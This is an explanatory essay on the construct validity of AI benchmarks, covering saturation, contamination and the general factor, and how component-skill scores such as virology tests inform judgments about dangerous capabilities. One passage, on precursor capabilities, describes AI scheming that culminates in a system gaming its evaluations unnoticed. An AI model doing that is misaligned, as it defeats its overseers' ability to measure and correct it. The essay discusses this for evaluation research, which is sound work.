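# Construct validity critiques of AI benchmarks and the forecasting of dangerous capabilities

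## What construct validity means and the case against general benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a dataset of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The items may be exam questions, photographs to label or programming tasks, and the result is usually a single number, such as the share of items a model got right. People usually read that number as a sign of something broader, such as the model's ability to reason or its understanding of medicine. Psychologists call this a construct, an abstract attribute that no instrument measures directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the stated construct.

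Construct validity comes from educational and psychological testing, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalised it in 1955. The 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test is therefore not valid or invalid in itself, and the same exam can be a good guide to one thing and a poor guide to another.

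### What an exam score says about a doctor

Suppose a doctor scores 85% on a written licensing exam, and a hospital takes the score as evidence of clinical competence. Content validity is about whether the questions cover all of clinical competence or only the part that is easy to test. A written exam can test whether the doctor knows which drug suits a patient with failing kidneys, but not whether the doctor can find a vein or notices that the patient is frightened. An exam may also measure skills that have little to do with medicine. If the questions are written in long, tangled sentences, for example, slow readers lose marks.

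Convergent and discriminant validity concern how a test's scores relate to other measures. If the exam measures clinical competence, its results should agree with other measures of clinical competence, such as ratings by senior colleagues on the ward (convergent validity), and agree less with measures of something else, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). If the scores matched vocabulary more closely than the ward ratings, the hospital would have reason to think the exam mainly measured vocabulary.

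Criterion validity is the extent to which test scores relate to an outcome outside the test, such as whether doctors with high scores later make fewer mistakes with real patients. This is often the evidence people most want, but it is usually scarce because it takes time to collect and somebody has to find a fair way of counting mistakes. A test can also have criterion validity without other kinds of validity, or the reverse. An exam might predict good practice although nobody can say which ability it measures, and another might cover the whole syllabus and predict nothing.

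The same questions arise in AI safety, where more is at stake. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test meant to show whether a model could substantially help cause severe harm, such as a biological attack. Evaluators cannot stage the attack, so they often use component-skill scores as a proxy for the ability to carry out or assist the whole task. Each of these scores measures one skill the task requires, such as troubleshooting virology experiments. Like the hospital, evaluators must judge how much they can infer about the whole task from such a score, but they cannot check their judgment by observing the task itself.

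### The 2021 critique

Later critics of benchmarks routinely cite *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 position paper by Raji, Bender and colleagues. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, and finds a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. The paper discusses image classifiers and early language models such as BERT, which are long obsolete, but its argument does not depend on them because it concerns what a score can mean.

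In the 1960s a benchmark was a program that a buyer ran on several computers to decide which one to purchase. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought a similar discipline to speech recognition and machine translation. Under what researchers later called the Common Task Framework, competitors received the same training data, worked on the same prediction task and submitted entries to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had once received results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Validity was fairly simple then. A speech transcription test was good if its recordings resembled the speech that people wanted transcribed.

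ImageNet and GLUE kept the framework but had broader purposes. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier datasets. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, later described it as an attempt to map the whole world of objects. GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine tasks on English sentences. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, contrasted people's general and flexible understanding of language with systems that could handle only one task, and offered the benchmark to encourage work on more general systems. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE tests whether what a model learned on one task helps it on others, but they object to treating it as a test of language understanding in general.

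They argue that this step holds only if the benchmarks' creators chose the tasks systematically, based on some theory of what seeing or understanding consists of. They find that the tasks look more like samples of convenience. ImageNet took almost all its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that researchers in another field had made for another purpose, and the categories range from individual breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's tasks, on their account, came from an informal survey of colleagues that produced 30 proposals, which the creators filtered mainly by licence, format and room for improvement.

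This account confuses GLUE with its successor, SuperGLUE. The 30 or so proposals and the filtering were part of SuperGLUE. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe a public call for tasks, after which they tested each remaining candidate on people and on a model, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the model. For GLUE itself, Wang and colleagues say they chose existing datasets because the field had already implicitly accepted them as challenging and interesting. This correction barely weakens the argument, because neither popularity among researchers nor a survey of them is a theory of language understanding. A task that is difficult for current models is useful to people who build models, but its difficulty doesn't mean it represents the construct.

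GLUE also provides some evidence of how much this matters. Alongside its scored tasks, it included a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, written by hand to find out what those tasks missed. Each example isolates some feature of language, such as double negation. By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people without special training. On the diagnostic set, however, Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that models reached a correlation of only 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, and did no better than chance on some features. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the 0.80 came from six language researchers and the 87.1 from laypeople.

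Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset can be general and that a bigger one would not help. ImageNet's objects tend to sit in the middle of the picture. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% from China, and a version built from Hindi searches would show different weddings and spices. GLUE consists of English sentences, alone or in pairs, but understanding what someone says also requires knowledge of the world and a guess at what the speaker has in mind.

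Taken alone, the objection that a benchmark contains finite data would also invalidate every exam. A licensing board that defines a field of knowledge and samples questions from it can still infer something about how candidates would answer questions it did not ask. ImageNet and GLUE had no such definition to sample from, so the objection that their data were chosen for convenience is much stronger than the objection that their data were finite.

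Competition then turns the benchmark into a target. ImageNet had an annual contest from 2010 to 2017, and GLUE and SuperGLUE have public leaderboards. In 2015 Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft said that a model beating the human score on SuperGLUE was an important milestone toward general AI. Leaderboards also encourage people to average results that do not belong together. Raji and colleagues take this point from Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), which compares two classic machine-learning tasks, telling iris species apart and telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for a botanist classifying irises, but even 99% may be too low for someone who intends to eat the mushroom, so the average of the two scores means very little. Wagstaff also reviewed 152 papers from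 a leading machine-learning conference in 2011 and found that 148 included experiments, and one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from.

Raji and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for concrete, well-scoped tasks whose context the creators spell out, and they grant that the deep-learning boom would not have happened without ImageNet. For broader abilities, they recommend that researchers instead write test items systematically to probe particular weaknesses, audit a system for harm to particular groups, study its errors, or remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. These proposals are sensible, but people who read general benchmarks mostly want to know how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried yet, and they can't learn that from an error analysis.

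There is some evidence that arbitrary benchmarks can help with this. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) are otherwise sympathetic to the critique, but they note in *Measurement to Meaning* that training methods which raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to improve performance on new tasks, which is a kind of criterion validity. Statistical studies have since found that capability benchmarks largely share one factor, so a haphazard collection of tasks may still measure something real, though not necessarily the ability the benchmarks are named for.

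### Whether the problem persisted

Raji and colleagues examined only two benchmarks, both famous, so their work gives little evidence of how common the fault was or whether the field acted on the criticism. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) investigated these questions for benchmarks of large language models. The study began with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A small language model removed the papers that were clearly off-topic, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these by hand and kept 445. For each paper, the reviewers recorded how it defined the attribute to be measured, where the test items came from, how the answers were scored and what the paper claimed from the results.

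Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Sampling had changed little since 2021. Items that happened to be at hand made up all of 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, and a benchmark that borrows them doesn't test how a model copes with awkward numbers. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

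Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model answers 72% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 70%, each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The first model's lead could easily be luck, and a reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell whether it is.

The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, counting even an argument that the tasks resembled real work. Fewer papers offered stronger evidence: about 35% compared their benchmark with others of similar attributes, a first step toward showing convergent validity, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, the closest thing in the review to evidence of criterion validity.

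These figures show that benchmark builders often fail to justify what they claim, not that any given benchmark is invalid. An exam board can set an excellent exam without ever publishing a validation study, or a bad one despite a long, scholarly justification. Finding out whether a benchmark is valid requires looking at how its scores behave. Later accounts tend to lose the distinction between an unjustified benchmark and an invalid one. In a short web summary of the review, Bean and colleagues warn that many "wins" could be simply due to chance. They could be, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that missing statistics do not turn every reported difference into noise. A gap of thirty points on a thousand questions is real even if no one reported an error bar. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further than the review supports when it calls many benchmarks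 "largely useless" for lack of evidence of validity.

The review has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). There is no earlier count to compare with, so these figures don't show whether practice was getting better or worse. The corpus also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialised journals. The first omission matters for dangerous capabilities because developers tend to report that kind of testing in their own documents.

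Missing evidence of validity is itself a problem for anyone who has to rely on a benchmark score, and outsiders often cannot supply it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) attributes this partly to the habit of publishing only total scores. Without a record of which questions each model answered correctly, nobody can work out what drives the total, and direct research on the validity of benchmarks remains limited. Studies such as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares fifty-six benchmarks, have begun to provide some of this evidence.

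### Tying validity to the claim

Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems, in detail. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, although contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, has probably inflated scores over time. GSM8K's creators also presented it as a probe of informal reasoning, but Bean and colleagues find it unclear how far a score supports conclusions about logical reasoning in general.

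Salaudeen and colleagues build a framework on this dependence. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An evaluator should therefore first write down the claim, then determine whether it is about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or about a construct. The evaluator should also determine whether the claim is about what the test measured or about something else and, if it is about something else, whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct. The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

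Their main example is GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers have presented scores on it as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Judging only by the evidence in the original GPQA paper, Salaudeen and colleagues consider claims of increasing breadth:

| Claim drawn from a GPQA score | Evidence it needs | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences | Content validity, and a check that results carry over to other settings | Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts; some topics may be missing |
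| The model can answer scientific questions in general | The same, plus criterion validity | Expert accuracy offers a standard; no comparison with real graduate exams |
| The model can reason in general | The same, plus convergent and discriminant validity | No comparison with other tests of reasoning; memorised knowledge might explain a high score |

The same score appears in each row, and it supports the narrowest claim reasonably well but not the broadest. A test that fails as a measure of reasoning can therefore still support a more modest claim. Recognizing this is a real advance on the 2021 critique, which gave the impression that a benchmark with a grand name and a haphazard set of tasks was of little use.

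A claim is harder to support when it depends on several constructs. Suppose a company argues from a high GPQA score that its model will diagnose patients well. The argument moves from the score to scientific reasoning, then to medical reasoning, and then to diagnosis, and each step needs its own evidence. Psychologists would look for a nomological network, a worked-out map of how constructs relate to one another and to what can be observed. Such maps exist for human intelligence, after a century of argument. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that none exists for AI systems and that their own ratings of the evidence are subjective. Evaluators can use the framework to decide which evidence to look for, but two careful evaluators may still disagree about whether they have enough of it.

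How much evidence is enough should depend on the harm a mistake could do, with far more required for medical triage than for puzzle games. This matters for regulation because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A score on virology troubleshooting questions supports, almost by itself, the claim that a model answers such questions well. The claim that the model would enable an untrained person to do the laboratory work is about a different outcome, which researchers could in principle measure. Under this framework, that claim requires criterion validity, meaning evidence that people using higher-scoring models get further in the laboratory work.

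## What statistical studies of benchmark scores show

With scores from enough models on enough benchmarks, researchers can test part of a benchmark's validity without reading its questions. For any two benchmarks, they calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and each should agree less with a benchmark of something else, such as social bias (discriminant validity).

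In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed also checking how much the method of measurement affects scores. Suppose a school measures both shyness and honesty, each with a questionnaire and with teachers' ratings. If the two questionnaires agree with each other more than the two measures of shyness do, the scores probably depend heavily on how pupils fill in questionnaires. Checks like this can show that two benchmarks measure the same thing, but not what that thing is or whether it matters beyond the benchmark scores.

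### Benchmarks that share a label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies these checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of them about capabilities and 39 about safety. Benchmark creators describe their aims in inconsistent terms, so the researchers first gave each benchmark a common label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". They then cut the set to 48 by dropping four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four on which the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers.

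Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Among those labelled refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), safety detection or bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A model that ranks near the top on one bias benchmark may rank near the bottom on another, so a claim that a model "scores well on bias" means little unless it names the benchmark.

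Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made. The researchers stress that a concept may have several real dimensions, especially in safety, where good behaviour depends on the user and the setting. They compare such concepts to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition that need not rise and fall together. The labels were also broad and partly the researchers' own, so two benchmarks under one label may have had different aims.

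Even a single safety benchmark appears to measure several tendencies. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied results from 81 AI models on HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. They tested how well different statistical models could predict responses that had been held back. The best statistical model that assumed a single tendency to refuse had a prediction error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better). One with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. HarmBench has 100 prompts about copyright and 56 about chemical or biological harm, so the overall score depends more on how an AI model treats copyright than on whether it would help with a weapon.

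The capability benchmarks agreed with each other too closely. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as rankings on different reasoning benchmarks matched each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also looked at individual answers and found that a statistical model with one shared ability predicted them nearly as well as a model with two. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Reasoning and knowledge may still be different things inside a model, but across these 53 models they rose together so closely that the benchmarks could not distinguish them.

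The format of a test also mattered. Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format (multiple choice, free response marked by exact match, or free response graded by another language model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. These results cover only three concepts and may not apply to others, but they are a reason for caution about using any multiple-choice test as a proxy for practical skill, because it may partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

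BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is the clearest case of a misleading name. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new commercial model, so an apparent fall in bias may partly reflect better reasoning.

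The same method can also support a benchmark's validity. Over-refusal benchmarks, designed to catch what refusal benchmarks miss, test whether a model turns down harmless requests. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, as expected if the two kinds of benchmark measure different things.

### The general factor

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is part of a wider pattern. Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. Psychologists call such a dimension a general factor and have found one in human mental tests for more than a century. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* did not adjust for this factor, as its researchers acknowledge, so it could have missed a real but smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge.

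Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured the factor in current models using a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark. The first principal component, the weighted average of the 12 scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. In random data of the same size, its share would exceed 15% only about one time in twenty.

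Zhu then tested whether the scores contain useful information beyond their average. Four of the benchmarks are proxies for paid professional work, and Zhu hid each in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a version with three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, since its 95% interval excludes zero. However, the average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used tree-based methods, which fitted the data worse overall. The four professional-work benchmarks also did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. The scores seem to have more than one dimension, but the average alone predicts almost as well.

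Establishing what the general factor consists of is harder. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language problems. The main factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. Zhu's 79.4% is a share of all the variance, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The factor also tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, which explained a little under half of its variation (R² = 0.474). Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and best understood as a proxy for model size.

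That claim is stronger than the results support. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The dominant factor split into smaller ones in Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score. But it split in almost the same way when the model kept the S-shaped curve and left out size, so the curve seems to explain most of the split. Besides, larger AI models may score higher because they are more able, in which case a factor that tracks size can still be an ability.

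Most developers of leading models do not publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor (R² of 0.505). Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval around the drop includes zero. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone will make scores on almost any two capability benchmarks correlate.

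The general factor is a partial answer to Raji and colleagues, since a model's results on eleven benchmarks predict its result on a twelfth fairly well. But it also weakens any claim about a particular skill. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, but it predicts reading scores very well because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, a score labelled "virology" could rise from one model to the next mainly because the newer model is better at everything.

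This may not matter much for forecasting as long as developers keep improving models across the board, since overall ability would then predict the virology score and perhaps whatever ability underlies it. It would matter if a developer removed virology papers from the training data, because the model might then do well on average but badly on virology, and correlations from conventionally trained models would not predict this.

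### Saturation and the limits of the scale

Even a valid benchmark can measure progress only over part of its range. Kearns uses a curve from educational testing that shows why:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, a is how sharply the score responds to ability, and c is the score from guessing. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25. If a is 1 and b is 0, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 adds about 17 percentage points to the score, but a rise from 4 to 5 or from −5 to −4 adds less than one point. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the middle of the curve will predict scores above 100%, and one who looks only at either end will see almost no progress even though ability is growing at the same pace.

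A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Its saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Values of 0.7 and above count as high.

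The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the formula gives an index of 0.94, which is very high saturation. With the full 1,000 questions, it gives 0.13, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the study is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating how many are saturated.

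The index also treats the highest score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all scored about 40% would therefore count as saturated, although the task would be far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. They add that saturation can be good news, because models that reach the true ceiling of a valid benchmark have mastered the task.

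Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping test questions private did not appear to reduce saturation, though this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as one that had lasted. The first version of ARC-AGI has since become saturated. By late November 2026, ten entries were tied at 98.5% on it in the results table of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the series.

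### How ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100%

The third version shows how short the informative part of the curve can be. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Using fewer moves earns a higher score. People can solve all of the games, but leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. A forecaster with only those scores could not have estimated a rate of improvement.

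ARC Prize's table gives 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, dated 9 July, and 99.95% for GPT-6, dated 2 September. These scores, eight weeks and 92 points apart, come from different test setups, the first from a standard setup and the second from an adapted one. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal software and keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. About 55 of the 92 points therefore remain when the setup is held constant, and the other 37 come from the software around the model.

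GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anyone tracking only the adapted scores would conclude that progress had stopped after September, because there was no room left on the scale, even though the standard scores were still rising.

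The right setup depends on the purpose. ARC Prize presents the standard setup as a fair comparison between developers and the adapted one as a test of what a model can do with the features built for it. A trend line requires the same setup throughout. An evaluator checking whether a capability is absent needs the best setup available, since a determined user would look for that setup too. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the prompting, tools and further training that bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation can change results a great deal even when the model itself is unchanged. In July, before GPT-6 came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported such a change for GPT-5.6, whose low score that month was partly due to settings.

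A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also does not settle the question of construct validity. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system has general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### Contamination

Contamination has the opposite effect to saturation, because a model that recalls answers from its training data can score higher without becoming more capable. Even exposure to related material can raise scores. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests models on software problems from public code repositories. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on it increasingly reflected exposure to those repositories rather than general coding ability.

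Researchers with access to the training data can search it for passages that overlap with the test. Outsiders rarely have that access, so they look for signs of overlap in the model's behaviour. They may check whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test item compared with a paraphrase. Some benchmark creators put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the files.

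Another approach is to change the names or numbers in a question, so that a memorised answer no longer helps. Kearns cites several studies in which such trivial changes shifted scores drastically. A drop in score is ambiguous, though, because a model may be sensitive to wording without having seen the original question. New questions avoid this problem if they are equally difficult. LiveBench, which *EvalSafetyGap* discusses among the responses to contamination, draws its questions from recent sources for this reason.

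Contamination can distort the trend in benchmark scores substantially while barely affecting how models rank. Rival developers train on much the same web pages, so contamination may raise all of their models' scores by similar amounts and leave the order intact. But test questions spread across the web as a benchmark ages, and later models have had more chances to see them, so scores rise faster than ability. Zhu reports that, in related work on a price index built from benchmark scores, removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6. Some of that shift may come from losing the subjects those benchmarks covered, but it is still large enough that forecasters cannot take stable rankings as a sign that the trend is reliable.

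## Reasoning from component-skill scores to dangerous capabilities

Virology benchmarks measure how well models answer questions, so even a perfectly measured trend in scores doesn't directly measure the risk of a biological attack. Suppose a model does well on questions about failed virology experiments, and an evaluator concludes that releasing it could lead to a disaster. The evaluator has made three inferences: that the model can troubleshoot experiments, that this skill enables it to carry out the whole task or help someone through it, and that this ability could lead to actual harm.

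The step from score to skill fails if the questions leaked into the training data, or if the model is mainly good at multiple choice. The step from skill to task fails if the person using the model lacks something else, such as materials or manual skill. The step from task to harm can also fail, because few people want to cause harm and others may stop those who do. An evaluator who is 80% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be about 51% sure that all three hold.

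### Skills the harmful act requires

The case for testing component skills is that a dangerous capability has to be built out of simpler ones. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call these simpler ones precursory capabilities and define them as "but for" skills, without which a certain action is impossible. They took the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to describe how accidents could unfold.

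Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must first be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools, and then needs the precision and knowledge of locks that make a competent locksmith. They propose arranging such skills on a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They sketch a gradient for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. It starts with the system's ability to reason about itself and ends with its ability to game evaluations unnoticed. Finding the early skills would warn developers while there was still time to act, and Pistillo and Stix want developers to report such findings to government AI safety institutes before deployment.

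*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests that standards bodies draw up these lists. The lists would replace thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which careful readers can interpret differently, and could also serve as a "best-guess forecasting tool".

A model that lacks a necessary skill cannot do the harmful act, but a model that has the skill may still be unable to do it. Nearly everyone can see a vault and hold a screwdriver, but hardly anyone could rob a bank. Competence as a locksmith is better evidence because it is less common among people who couldn't carry out the robbery. The strength of a high score as evidence therefore depends on how common the skill is among models that lack the full capability, and a list of necessary skills doesn't include that information. The list also doesn't show how fast models progress toward the full capability,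 so a forecaster could use it to guess what comes next but would need other evidence to guess when.

The "but for" definition is also harder to apply when the concern is that a model will help a person cause harm. A model that can't interpret a photograph of a failed experiment may still be useful to someone who can, so a low score on reading images rules out very little. The definition fits scheming better, because the model would have to do everything itself. In biology, an evaluator has to show both that the task requires the skill and that the user couldn't get that skill elsewhere.

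### What a high or low score is worth

Evidence from testing a necessary skill can be lopsided, as in this invented example. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability scores high on a component test 95% of the time. A model without it scores high 50% of the time, because it may have this skill but lack others.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable, and 190 of those score high. Of the 800 incapable models, 400 also score high. So 190 of the 590 high scorers are capable, or about 32%, compared with 10 of the 410 low scorers, or about 2%. A high score therefore raises the evaluator's estimate that a model is capable only from 20% to 32%, while a low score nearly rules out the capability.

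The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the starting chance at 20%.

| Invented case | Capable models scoring high | Incapable models scoring high | Chance of the capability after a high score | Chance after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Poor elicitation | 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Test that incapable models rarely pass | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

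Poor elicitation mainly makes it harder to rule out a capability. If clumsy prompting or missing tools make capable models score low 30% of the time, a model with a low score still has a 13% chance of having the capability, more than five times the earlier figure. If nearly every model passes a test, a high score provides almost no information, and the estimate stays at about 20%. Ruling a capability in requires a test that incapable models usually fail. Such a test has to resemble the whole task, which makes it expensive and, in biology, possibly dangerous to run.

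Testing several necessary skills may be an easier way to raise confidence that a model has the dangerous capability, but the gain depends on how independent the results are. If a model scores high on three tests like the original one, and results are independent among capable models and among incapable ones, the chance that it is capable rises from 32% to 63%. The general factor in capability scores makes such independence unlikely. If every incapable model that passed one test also passed the other two, the extra tests would add almost nothing to the original 32%.

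### Three biology benchmarks

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out this capability, but did not say that the model had it.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence behind such decisions at eight developers. They found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These are shares of the number of evaluations, so they don't show how much weight each company gave to benchmark results. Ho and Berg knew of no published information on biological testing from four of the eight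 developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

The three most common benchmarks test rather different things. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and chemistry. Many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the benchmark was meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would be a useful research assistant, with tasks such as interpreting figures and working with biological sequences. In one part, the model has to find errors planted in published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that the planted errors resemble real mistakes, and point out that a malicious user could look up the correct version.

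They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. It measures how well models troubleshoot virology experiments, often from a picture as well as text. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created it, tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge people pick up at work and seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

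OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and the experts scored 22%, but this doesn't show that o3 was twice as good at virology. The experts can do laboratory work despite their low score, so the score is plainly not a measure of that ability. A high score does support the claim that a model gives better written answers to hard practical questions than many specialists do, which matters for a beginner who has no specialist to ask.

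Scores also depend on the test's format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared two versions of the test in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*. When models had to choose a single correct answer, o3 and the older o1 tied at 59%. In SecureBio's recommended version, which requires selecting every correct answer in a list, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may therefore have hidden progress between the two models. The experts' 22.1% also comes from the harder version, so comparing it with a model's single-answer score overstates how well the model did relative to the experts.

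Reed and colleagues suggest that the experts' score can serve as a natural threshold below which risk can be ruled out. This seems to put too much trust in the test. A model that knows less than an expert might still teach a beginner a great deal, just as a graduate student who knows less than a professor can.

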